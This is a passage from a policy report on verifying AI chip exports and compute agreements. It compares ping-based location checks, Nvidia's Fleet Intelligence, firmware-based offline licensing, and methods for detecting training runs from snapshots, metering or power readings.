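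| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| One-way delay to Osaka | 4.665 ms | 24.24 ms |
| Limit at the speed of light in fibre | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum | 1,400 km | 7,272 km |
| Does the fibre limit rule out Shanghai, about 1,370 km from Osaka? | Yes | No |
| Does the vacuum limit rule it out? | No, by about 30 km | No |

The location check works as intended if it assumes signals travel no faster than light in fibre, but if it assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, it fails to clear an honest owner in Tokyo. Some kinds of link are faster than fibre, so only the vacuum limit is physically impossible to beat. Brass and Aarne applied the vacuum limit to measured delays and expected it to fail honest chips quite often, perhaps more than half the time.

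The implementation note suggests a different way to convert delay to distance. Landmarks would measure the delays between one another and fit a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95% of the measurements inside it. The curve allows for the detours and congestion of real networks, so the circles get smaller. But the maximum distance is no longer a physical limit, since about 5% of the measurements exceed it. BIS could accept that error rate when choosing which data centres to inspect, but a rival government in a compute agreement probably could not.

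Using a closer landmark helps more than refining the formula that converts delay into distance. If a landmark in Tokyo received a chip's reply within a millisecond of sending a request, the chip could be at most 150 km away, even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. This limit would not depend on assumptions about signal speed in fibre. Chips in one data centre generally share its connections, so one well-placed landmark could verify the location of thousands of them.

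Brass and Aarne thought that several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world for this purpose. South America and Western Europe would need only a few each because they are far from the restricted countries, while parts of East Asia might need one for each large city. AI Frontiers estimates that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide, a more demanding goal. Taiwan is among the hardest places to cover. The strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on the Taiwanese side would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out the mainland, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

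### Pings, inspections and their costs

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and geolocation in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), which Feldgoise discussed in an interview with Tavenner. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, and every other method fell short on security.

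They recommend that BIS initially accept any method that meets the criteria. Those criteria would probably exclude some methods that Huizenga's amendment allows. A company's statement that all its chips are accounted for costs very little but is hard to call verifiable unless somebody checks the chips.

To compare costs, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not outperform pings in any of them. The ranking is therefore robust to the assumptions the team varied, but the team had to assume how well pings work, which a simulation cannot test. The result is still easy to believe, because each inspection requires another trip, while a landmark can check the same chips again at almost no extra cost.

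*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million and of running the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the higher figure comes to $12.50 per chip per year, for chips that can cost $25,000 or more. The paper credits these numbers to Brass and Aarne, but their report gives a much lower total of under $1 million to set up and run the system for several years. The number of landmarks may explain the difference. Several dozen would fit Brass and Aarne's total, while 500 at $5,000 to $25,000 a year each would fit the 2026 paper's range. Neither estimate includes the salaries of the people who would have to investigate suspicious results.

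Avellar, an independent researcher, and Grunewald, of IAPS, limited themselves to methods that BIS, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year. They rated the ways of checking location as follows:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Relatively established |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established |
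| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Relatively established |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Novel |
| Ping-based location verification | High | Not invasive | Novel |

In a random return request, BIS would pick chips by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a tenth of a large order were missing, a request for 22 chips would have about a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip.

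Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, whereas the CSET team found inspections by mail insufficiently secure. They may disagree about how well embassy staff could spot a fake. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner might send a replica or move a serial number to another chip, and say staff would need training to recognise this.

The two studies mostly agree about pings. Avellar and Grunewald would use them as a continuous first check and follow up anomalies by video or in person. Feldgoise also regards physical inspections as a supplement to pings, although he says pings have serious limitations.

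### Tests on chips and on ordinary servers

There is much less evidence from actual AI chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act cite working prototypes on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald also report that a "rudimentary version" has run successfully on H100s, but they don't give the number of chips, the distances or the error. Such a prototype can show that an H100 can take part in the exchange, but not how often the landmark would identify the correct country.

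The best error figures come from experiments on ordinary internet servers. The implementation note cites 2022 work by Kohls and colleagues, who used 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 machines and achieved a median error of under 100 km in Europe. In 2024, Sheng and colleagues reported similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. These results are relevant to AI chips because most of the error comes from network delays, which do not depend on the type of processor sending the message.

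But Europe and the United States have unusually dense networks, and many known smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia. The note warns that internet providers in less developed networks may send domestic traffic through another country, and says that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing. A larger error would not matter everywhere, since an estimate for a data centre in Johor could be wrong by 500 km and still exclude China.

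*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports measurements on AI chips, though not on H100s. The method located a B200 to within 79 km and a V100, a much older Nvidia chip, to within 298 km. The B200 result was more precise because there were more landmarks nearby. At fibre speed, a single landmark could produce a limit of 79 km only if the reply arrived within about 0.8 milliseconds, so this precision depends on having a server very close to the chip.

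The method is meant for rented chips when the customer cannot access a signed proof of identity. It identifies a chip by a physical "fingerprint", small measurable differences between individual chips, rather than by a key. The paper claims only that this can check identity and approximate location when the host cooperates. An uncooperative host could add delay or stop responding.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by a hardware fingerprint. The usual method relies on a key, which they worry someone with physical access could extract. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. That is promising, but small tests cannot rule out an error rate of one in a thousand, which would misidentify 100 chips in a fleet of 100,000. The fingerprint also doesn't show how far away a chip is.

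### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated a location feature that customers would install as an optional software update. The feature would use the security functions of Nvidia's latest chips and estimate their location from delays in communication with servers that Nvidia runs. This is essentially ping-based location verification, with those servers as the landmarks.

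Other descriptions are vaguer about the method. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* quotes Nvidia as saying that the location feature relies on "network-level telemetry and system configuration data" and not on GPS. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the feature's accuracy is comparable to that of other internet-based services. Many such services only look up an internet address, which a proxy can disguise. How well the tool would work against a dishonest owner therefore depends heavily on how much weight Nvidia gives to the timing.

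The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), it is free for owners of data-centre chips from the Hopper generation onwards. A small program that the customer installs on each server sends data on the chips' health, power use and configuration to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia has published the program's code, so customers can inspect what it does. Most customers probably want the software mainly to find faulty chips, which gives honest owners a reason to run it even if no one is worried about smuggling.

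Nvidia also offers a cryptographic check of each chip's integrity through the service, but it worked only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, according to *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, daily.dev's summary of the company's announcement. An H100 is a Hopper chip, so the check would not work on it. Fleet Intelligence could still list the chip and estimate its location, but Nvidia would depend more on what the customer's server reports. The gap is substantial, because Epoch AI assumed that only about half of the chips smuggled to China in 2025 were Blackwells.

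On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips these companies have and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

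Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. The figure is Nvidia's own and does not show how many of those chips the tool has located correctly. The tool was optional before the announcement, so it probably covered mostly customers with nothing to hide. Independent researchers could test its accuracy by enrolling chips in data centres at known locations and comparing Nvidia's estimates with those locations.

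Making the tool compulsory reduces self-selection, but only among cloud providers. Such a rule could have applied to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It would probably not have applied to the fake property company in the Florida case or to the Taiwanese firm that had no space for its servers, because neither sold cloud computing. Nvidia also decides which providers have to comply.

The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* contrasts the requirement with Nvidia's earlier statement that "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Strictly speaking, the two are compatible, because customers know about the software and install it themselves.

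### Silent chips, stored chips and distant users

A landmark can measure a chip's maximum distance only if the chip responds. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators treat a chip as suspicious if it stops reporting its location. Some chips will stop for innocent reasons, but probably not many. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. In a fleet of 100,000, that would be around 450 chips a year, or little more than one a day. If 100 of one buyer's chips stopped reporting in a week, BIS would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

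A chip also cannot respond to location checks while it is in a crate or a warehouse. If a smuggler diverts a shipment before anyone installs the chips, the landmarks cannot detect the move because there is no earlier location to compare with the new one. A deadline for installing the chips might have helped in the Megaspeed case, but it would still give the smuggler a head start, and an honest buyer whose building was late would need an extension.

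The method also works only if the owner cannot copy the chip's key. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents place the key on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Removing it would require highly specialised tools, which a well-funded buyer might have, but each chip has its own key, so the buyer would have to repeat the work for every chip. A chip's fingerprint might eventually provide a second proof of its identity. The central register that Brass and Aarne recommend would also make cheating harder, because a dishonest owner would have to make a chip appear to be in a particular place rather than anywhere outside the restricted countries.

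Even a perfectly accurate location would not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is correct, and better timing would not resolve it, so BIS has to address remote access through its rules on cloud customers. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but that argument looks weaker since Nvidia put its software on more than 100,000 chips. Export enforcement does not require continuous tracking, because a weekly reply would be enough to notice that a server had left Malaysia.

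A slow reply means that a chip might be in China or anywhere else inside the circle. To prove that it was in China, BIS would need a very fast reply to a landmark there or just across the border, and Brass and Aarne warn that a hostile government could take over a landmark on its own territory. Pings can give BIS a reason to open an investigation, but prosecutors would need other evidence to win a case.

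### Why an imperfect check suited export enforcement

Brass and Aarne compare location verification to an email spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. Suppose pings and follow-up checks expose only one in five diverted servers. A smuggler who diverts ten would still have about an 89% chance of having at least one exposed, and investigators could use that server to trace the others. This assumes that each server is detected independently. A trick that hides one server might hide all ten, so the true figure could be much lower. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for BIS and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

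BIS also needs to learn only whether the chip is outside a short list of countries. This does not depend on what the chip is computing, so the landmark needs no access to the owner's data. The location estimate can also be very approximate in most parts of the world. Much of the necessary hardware is already in place, and Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia. A government that wanted to act on smuggling within a year or two had few other technical options for chips already in use.

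Researchers interested in treaties expect less from the method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists ping-based tracking as highly feasible within two to four years but notes its low precision. It adds that a strong version of FlexHEG, the proposed secure processor that could enforce many kinds of rules, would make location checks unnecessary. Governments could then trust the processor to enforce an agreement wherever the chip was.

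Brass and Aarne placed treaty verification in the same category as the hardest export-control cases, where the adversary has large resources and does not mind being caught. They thought such cases required "provably secure" protection, and they did not claim that pings provide it. Their preference for pings therefore makes most sense if they were mainly trying to catch smugglers, as their report says.

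Avellar and Grunewald are more hopeful about later uses, arguing that export controls would let governments test verification methods that broader AI agreements might one day need. The software and much of the experience could carry over, but the landmarks might not, because Nvidia currently runs them and reports to the Commerce Department. China would hardly accept measurements from an American company's servers as proof that the United States was keeping its side of an agreement.

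## Offline licensing: chips that need a current licence to run

When a chip fails a location check, BIS has a reason to investigate, but the chip keeps working. Under offline licensing, it would eventually stop, because it runs only while it holds a valid digital licence and the regulator can decline to send the next one. CNAS and RAND both described such licences in January 2024 but did not work out a specific design. Petrie (2024) worked one out that April in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, aiming for the simplest version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update.

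### How the chip checks its licence

The licence is a small file that contains the chip's device number, the licence's own number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. The check then works like this:

1. When the chip starts, it looks for a stored licence. It accepts one only if the signature is genuine, the device number is its own, the allowance is plausible, and the licence number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
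2. The chip records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot easily change, and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
4. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

The device number stops an owner from using one licence on a thousand chips, and the rising licence number stops the same licence from working twice. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. The chip does not need to identify what it is computing, and it does not need an internet connection, since the owner of an isolated data centre could email the device numbers to the regulator and carry the licences in.

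In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip without a licence slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of halting, so a month's work would take more than eight years. O'Gara and colleagues point to a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some functions of chips they already own.

### A diverted batch with 720-hour licences

Suppose the regulator issues licences for 720 hours of use. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, each licence would allow about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles. (Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵, which would last just under a week.) A company in Malaysia buys 800 chips, loads one new licence onto each and ships them to Shenzhen. If the buyer there runs the chips constantly, they stop within 30 days unless someone renews the licences. Switching them off at night would not make the licences last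 longer, because in Petrie's design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence.

An eight-chip server would provide 5,760 chip-hours in those 30 days. That is worth about $11,500 at $2 per chip-hour, and less than $29,000 even at $5. The Financial Times found smuggled servers selling in China for about $489,000. A buyer who expected the licence check to work would pay far less than that, so the smuggler would make no profit.

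Licensing also handles stored chips better than pings do. However long a chip sits in a warehouse, it can run for at most 720 hours before it needs a new licence.

But the chips stop only if their licence isn't renewed, and the Malaysian company could keep applying. Each month it could falsely tell the regulator that the chips are in Johor, then email the new licence file to Shenzhen. Petrie notes that smugglers would have to make false applications, and that a regulator could cut off chips that an inspector found missing. The regulator still needs an inspection or a location check to know which licences to refuse. It could renew a licence only if the chip had recently responded to a nearby landmark server.

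Spare licences cause a similar problem. An honest owner would want a few in reserve, because every restart uses one up and the regulator's office might be slow. But a diverted chip with three unused licences would run for 90 days instead of 30. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

Shorter licences would reduce the problem but fill up the chip's secure memory. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits there, and each licence could use one. Monthly licences would need 60 bits over five years, without counting restarts. Licences of 10¹⁵ cycles would need about 270 bits over the same period.

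### Could existing chips do it within a year?

Petrie's design needs three hardware features:

- firmware verification, so that the chip starts only with firmware its maker has signed;
- rollback protection, so that the owner cannot go back to an older version without the licence check;
- secure memory that keeps its contents without power, to hold the device number and the record of used licences.

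Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that a chip maker could install it on new and previously sold chips within a year. He based his view that existing hardware was good enough on Nvidia's description of the H100, which lists firmware verification and rollback protection. He inferred that the chip also has secure memory, because rollback protection needs somewhere to store the lowest permitted version number. He did not know how much of that memory was free.

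Later work mostly accepts that a firmware version could be introduced quickly but doubts that it would be secure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says firmware could come relatively soon but warns that well-resourced owners might tamper with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that several companies, including Apple, Intel and Nvidia, have had failures in the kind of firmware verification Petrie relies on. It adds that leading AI chips lack a dedicated security module, which was central to CNAS's design. O'Gara and colleagues call research on AI chip licensing "nascent" and list the suitability of existing firmware verification as an open question.

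Ansari, reviewing the field two years after Petrie's paper, rates licensing as "near-term" (needing engineering but no fundamental research) if it builds on the security features that chips already have for commercial customers. The rating is "requires R&D" for licensing that could withstand a determined state with physical access to the chips. Petrie had made claims only for the first kind of licensing.

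The year he had in mind ended in April 2025 without any public sign of such an update. His estimate assumed that a chip maker would do the work, so this does not refute it. Outsiders could not do it alone because, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains, chip designs are mostly secret, and a chip with firmware verification rejects any update that its maker has not signed. This probably helps explain why supporters of licensing, unlike supporters of location checks, had no working prototypes on H100s to cite.

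A licensing scheme that relies on firmware alone has several weaknesses. Whoever has the chip can try to tamper with it, and Petrie hoped only that this would be too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. A flaw in one signed version of the firmware remains exploitable on every chip whose owner declines to update. The scheme also depends on the regulator and the chip maker keeping their signing keys secret. Chips already smuggled into China would be unaffected, because nobody there would install the update.

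*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposed a design that would be much harder to defeat, with thousands of small locks spread across the chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip cannot do without. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Each licence would work only for a random number that the lock had just generated, so an owner could not store licences to use after a restart. As a result, after a power cut, a data centre could not restart until it had reached the licensor. The locks would also have to wait for a new generation of chips, which would take years to replace the old one.

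### From one batch to every chip

The same licensing mechanism on the chip can serve both purposes that Petrie's 2024 paper names, enforcing export controls and preventing dangerous training runs. To enforce export controls, the regulator refuses to renew the licences for one diverted batch of chips. Petrie writes that regulators could delay licences more broadly if a model somewhere turned out to have very dangerous capabilities.

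A regulator could also use licences to limit training runs, although less precisely. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a 720-hour licence allows about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations at full speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 39,000 such licences. The regulator could keep a developer's runs below that size by capping the number of licences it received, but the cap would also limit the chips that serve the developer's customers.

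Writers have proposed offline licensing for different purposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends periodic authorisation by firmware to supplement export controls and reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Petrie's design for a "pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt large training runs. In their summary, O'Gara and colleagues present licensing as a way to enforce safety standards, but their technical chapter starts with exports to places where thieves or resellers might divert the chips.

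Even among treaty proposals, though, only a minority include licensing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include firmware-based licensing, four include kill switches, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Koopmanschap co-wrote one of the three licensing proposals. He and Barten value licensing because it would leave inspectors less to do on site.

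### Who signs the licence

In 2024, Petrie did not specify who the regulator should be, but he thought it should not be the chip maker, which might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Nvidia could still distribute licences that someone else had signed. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the compute provider authorise the chips.

If BIS were the licensor, it could apply its existing export rules. It would license only exported chips, and could refuse a renewal without asking another government. Washington could therefore shut down a buyer's data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf within a month, because of a diversion or for any other reason.

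Several governments could share the power instead. Petrie suggested that a licence might need signatures from, say, two-thirds of a group of regulators, mainly as protection against the theft of one key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which he wrote with three co-authors, describes other rules. The choice decides who can stop whom:

| Whose signature a chip needs | Can one government stop all the chips? | Can one government keep its own chips running? |
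|---|---|---|
| The United States only | Yes, the United States | Yes, the United States |
| Any one of several governments | No | Yes |
| A majority of three or more | No | No |
| All of them | Yes | No |

The second rule would reassure a buyer who feared an American cut-off, but it could not enforce a compute agreement, because each member could license its own forbidden training run. Enforcement would require approval from a majority of members or from all of them. If the United States and China were the only members, a majority would mean both, so either could halt the other's licensed chips, and its own, by refusing to sign for a month. Ansari notes that no prototype of such joint approval exists, and that nobody has settled what should happen if a government fails to respond.

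An international licensor would also depend on the chip maker. In the 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so whoever signs the firmware can replace the regulator. BIS could accept that because Nvidia is an American company. China would have to trust Nvidia never to issue firmware with a different key for American data centres, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. Petrie's 2025 design builds the key into the circuit, which prevents later changes, but each side would need to inspect how the other makes its chips.

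Existing chips are a further difficulty for an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A licensor cannot make unknown owners install an update. Export controls could still work on future shipments, but a party to an agreement would have to worry about what the unlicensed chips were being used to train.

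*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal for the US AI Action Plan that would have required continuous licensing of chips used for the most advanced models. It identifies the most immediate objection as the question of why leading AI nations would accept such checks in their own chips. A government that controls exports can avoid this question by making the licensing mechanism a condition of sale to foreign buyers.

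### Foster's plan, before and after the bill

One might expect the shift in focus to smuggling to favour offline licensing over other mechanisms, because there is little reason to smuggle a chip that will soon stop working. Bill Foster seems to have thought so, since the plan he described to Reuters in May 2025 would have tracked chips and kept unlicensed ones from booting.

When he and seven colleagues introduced the House bill on 15 May, it no longer included the boot lock. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), a podcast released that day, describes only location verification. The most likely reason is that Tom Cotton had introduced his Senate version six days earlier with only location verification, and a matching House bill could attract Republicans. By June 2026 the sponsors had also dropped the study of ways to make illicit chips less useful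 and added the clause on kill switches.

Foster returned to the idea in November 2026. He intends to introduce stricter legislation in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Argentine news site Infobae points out that the Chip Security Act could reveal where a diverted chip was but could not disable it, a gap the licences would fill.

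The claim that the new focus favoured offline licensing is weak. Licensing was central to the export-control proposals of early 2024, before most of the publicity about smuggling. As smuggling became the main concern in Congress, location checks were added to the bill and licensing was dropped. The best support for the claim is that Foster kept the idea of licensing and revived it during the Megaspeed scandal. Even then, he predicted pressure on chip companies to verify location.

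In their 2026 study, Avellar and Grunewald list ten methods for the near term, including pings but not licences. They deliberately chose methods that detect violations, whereas licensing mainly punishes them, so leaving licensing out is not further evidence against it.

### Why location checks went first

One practical reason is that a regulator has to find diverted chips before it can refuse to license them. Location checks are therefore useful on their own, but licensing needs some kind of check, because otherwise someone could email each month's licence to whoever holds the diverted chips.

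Mistakes also do much more harm under licensing. A licence that fails to arrive stops the owner's work, while a false alarm from a landmark only means the owner has to answer some questions. At $2 per chip-hour, a data centre with 16,000 chips would lose about $768,000 for each day it was stopped. Spare licences would keep it running, but they would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would refuse to give someone else that much leverage over them. He rates remote disablement as needing research technically but as "speculative" politically. Nvidia could present location software as a fleet-management tool, but an expiring licence would be hard to describe as anything other than a way to turn off the customer's chips.

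Supporters of the Chip Security Act could also point to audits as an alternative to pings, but an audit cannot replace a lock meant to stop the chip.

Petrie thought Nvidia might accept offline licensing if it let the company sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. But in January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case review for H200 sales to China without asking for offline licensing, so Nvidia had less to gain from offering it.

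Foster's new proposal would have to specify how often a chip must check its licence. His 2025 plan concerned checks at boot, and in 2026 he spoke of verifying the licence before a chip could connect. A chip that checked only at those times could run for months after its licence lapsed if it was not restarted. Petrie's meter is meant to prevent this, but it requires a steady supply of new licences, and an interruption could stop an honest customer's work.

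## Workload verification: checking what chips compute

Petrie's licence meter measures how long a chip runs but not what it computes. That is enough for export controls, because a diverted chip should not be running at all. Under a compute agreement, most chips would be lawful and only certain uses would be prohibited, so inspectors would need to know something about the computation.

### A cluster that passes one check and fails the other

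Suppose two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A company declares a data centre with 100,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the limit in about 29 days. If the company is still training the same model on day 30, it has broken the agreement. A location check would not detect the violation, because no chip has moved.

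If a smuggler took one of these chips to Shenzhen and a small firm used it to translate documents, the location check should fail, or at least stop getting quick replies. A workload check would pass the chip, because a single chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

| | Declared cluster on day 30 | Smuggled chip doing small jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Passes | Fails or gets no quick reply |
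| Workload check | Fails | Passes |

An inspector has to tell training from inference and add up the operations that went into each model. If the company spent the 29 days answering customers' questions with a finished model, the declared cluster would also perform 10²⁶ operations without breaking the limit, so an inspector who only counted operations could misjudge it.

The inspector also has to know about every large cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed above, 10,000 hidden chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

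### Snapshots, a training record and a recomputed sample

Shavit's scheme of 2023 deals with the declared chips in five steps:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It computes a hash of the copy, a short code that in practice only those weights could produce. The firmware stores the hash where the owner cannot change it, or signs it with the chip's key and sends it to the inspector's server.
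2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints. It gives the inspector only hashes of this record, which commit it to the contents without revealing them.
3. The inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a training record that leads to those weights. The two sides load the record into a small cluster that both of them trust and that has no outside connection. There they retrain a few short stretches, from one checkpoint to the next, and compare the results.
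5. If the record holds up, software on the same cluster checks it against the rules, for example by adding up the operations or searching the data for banned material.

The inspector recomputes only samples because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. The results need only match approximately, since small hardware variations make even identical runs diverge.

Inspectors need to check only a few chips to detect a large forbidden training run. Suppose a company owns a million chips and uses 100,000 of them to keep training a model for 30 days after it has passed the limit. If each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, 95% of the 100,000 will hold the hash of at least one snapshot from that period. Only these snapshots prove a violation, because before then the company could still have stopped in time. A chip picked at random from the million has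 a 9.5% chance of holding such a hash, so inspecting 24 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one.

Smaller runs are harder to find. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would occupy about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. Epoch AI has since counted 20.2 million advanced chips, which would roughly double the work if they were as fast as Shavit assumed.

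Recomputation is the weakest step. Shavit adapted it from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool the original version. A treaty violator would be a harder opponent than a model thief, because it has the true training record to work from and may be willing to use more computing on the forgery than on the training. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before a run starts, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will save. But this does not easily extend to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to train R1, because the model generates much of its training data during the run.

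AI chips also run climate simulations and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for the firmware to detect training. He would have exempted a share of each owner's chips until someone found one, so his guarantee would have covered only the chips that owners agreed to have monitored.

### Meters and the FlexHEG enclosure

Compute metering is simpler than recording snapshots because the chip only has to count its operations. Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, which track operations, memory use and traffic between chips. But Nvidia built these counters to find faults, and the firmware can access them, so they would be the easiest to cheat. The second design would spread the meter across thousands of small blocks on the chip, like the locks in Petrie's 2025 off-switch. The third is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled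 guarantee).

In the FlexHEG design, each AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, all data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in or out, so it could count, sign and encrypt them. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the deletion of its secrets, including the signing key. The owner could also have the enclosure destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

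For the 100,000-chip cluster, each guarantee processor would sign a count of its share of the training operations, about 10²¹ if the run reached the limit of 10²⁶. The processors would combine these counts over authenticated links into a single signed statement that training the model took fewer operations than the limit. The other government would not learn the exact number or anything else about the model. The processors could also certify that no model above the limit had ever been trained on those chips.

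The same hardware could enforce rules as well as verify claims, for example by stopping a run if the developer had not tested the model for dangerous capabilities. But the guarantee processor could not detect a user's intentions, such as whether someone using a model to search software for weaknesses wants to repair them or exploit them.

FlexHEG needs a lot of engineering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists requirements for the guarantee processor that include a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and enough speed to carry out the checks. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much sending all of an AI chip's traffic through another processor would slow the chip.

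### Tests of 2026

The experiments of 2026 had the more modest aim of recognising training from its physical effects, such as power use, without looking at the model or its data. Researchers measured these effects in different places, and the place of measurement largely determines whom an inspector has to trust.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to identify training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and built a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Ansari had written in April that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari did so over five rounds, improving the disguises and the classifier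 in turn. The classifier still caught most disguised training but did much worse on the hardest cases.

About 3% of the runs that were not training were wrongly flagged as training. At that rate, one check of 100,000 chips not used for training would flag about 3,000 of them. A company that owns its chips also controls the software that reports the readings, so it could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware would prevent this, which brings back part of the problem that FlexHEG is meant to solve.

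Inspectors who use a sensor outside the chip don't have to rely on the owner's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they could tell training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy. Training was recognizable mainly by the drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights. Disguising the training slowed it by 28% to 69%. If a large cluster slowed by as much, the 29-day run would take 40 to 94 days, which would give inspectors more time to notice it.

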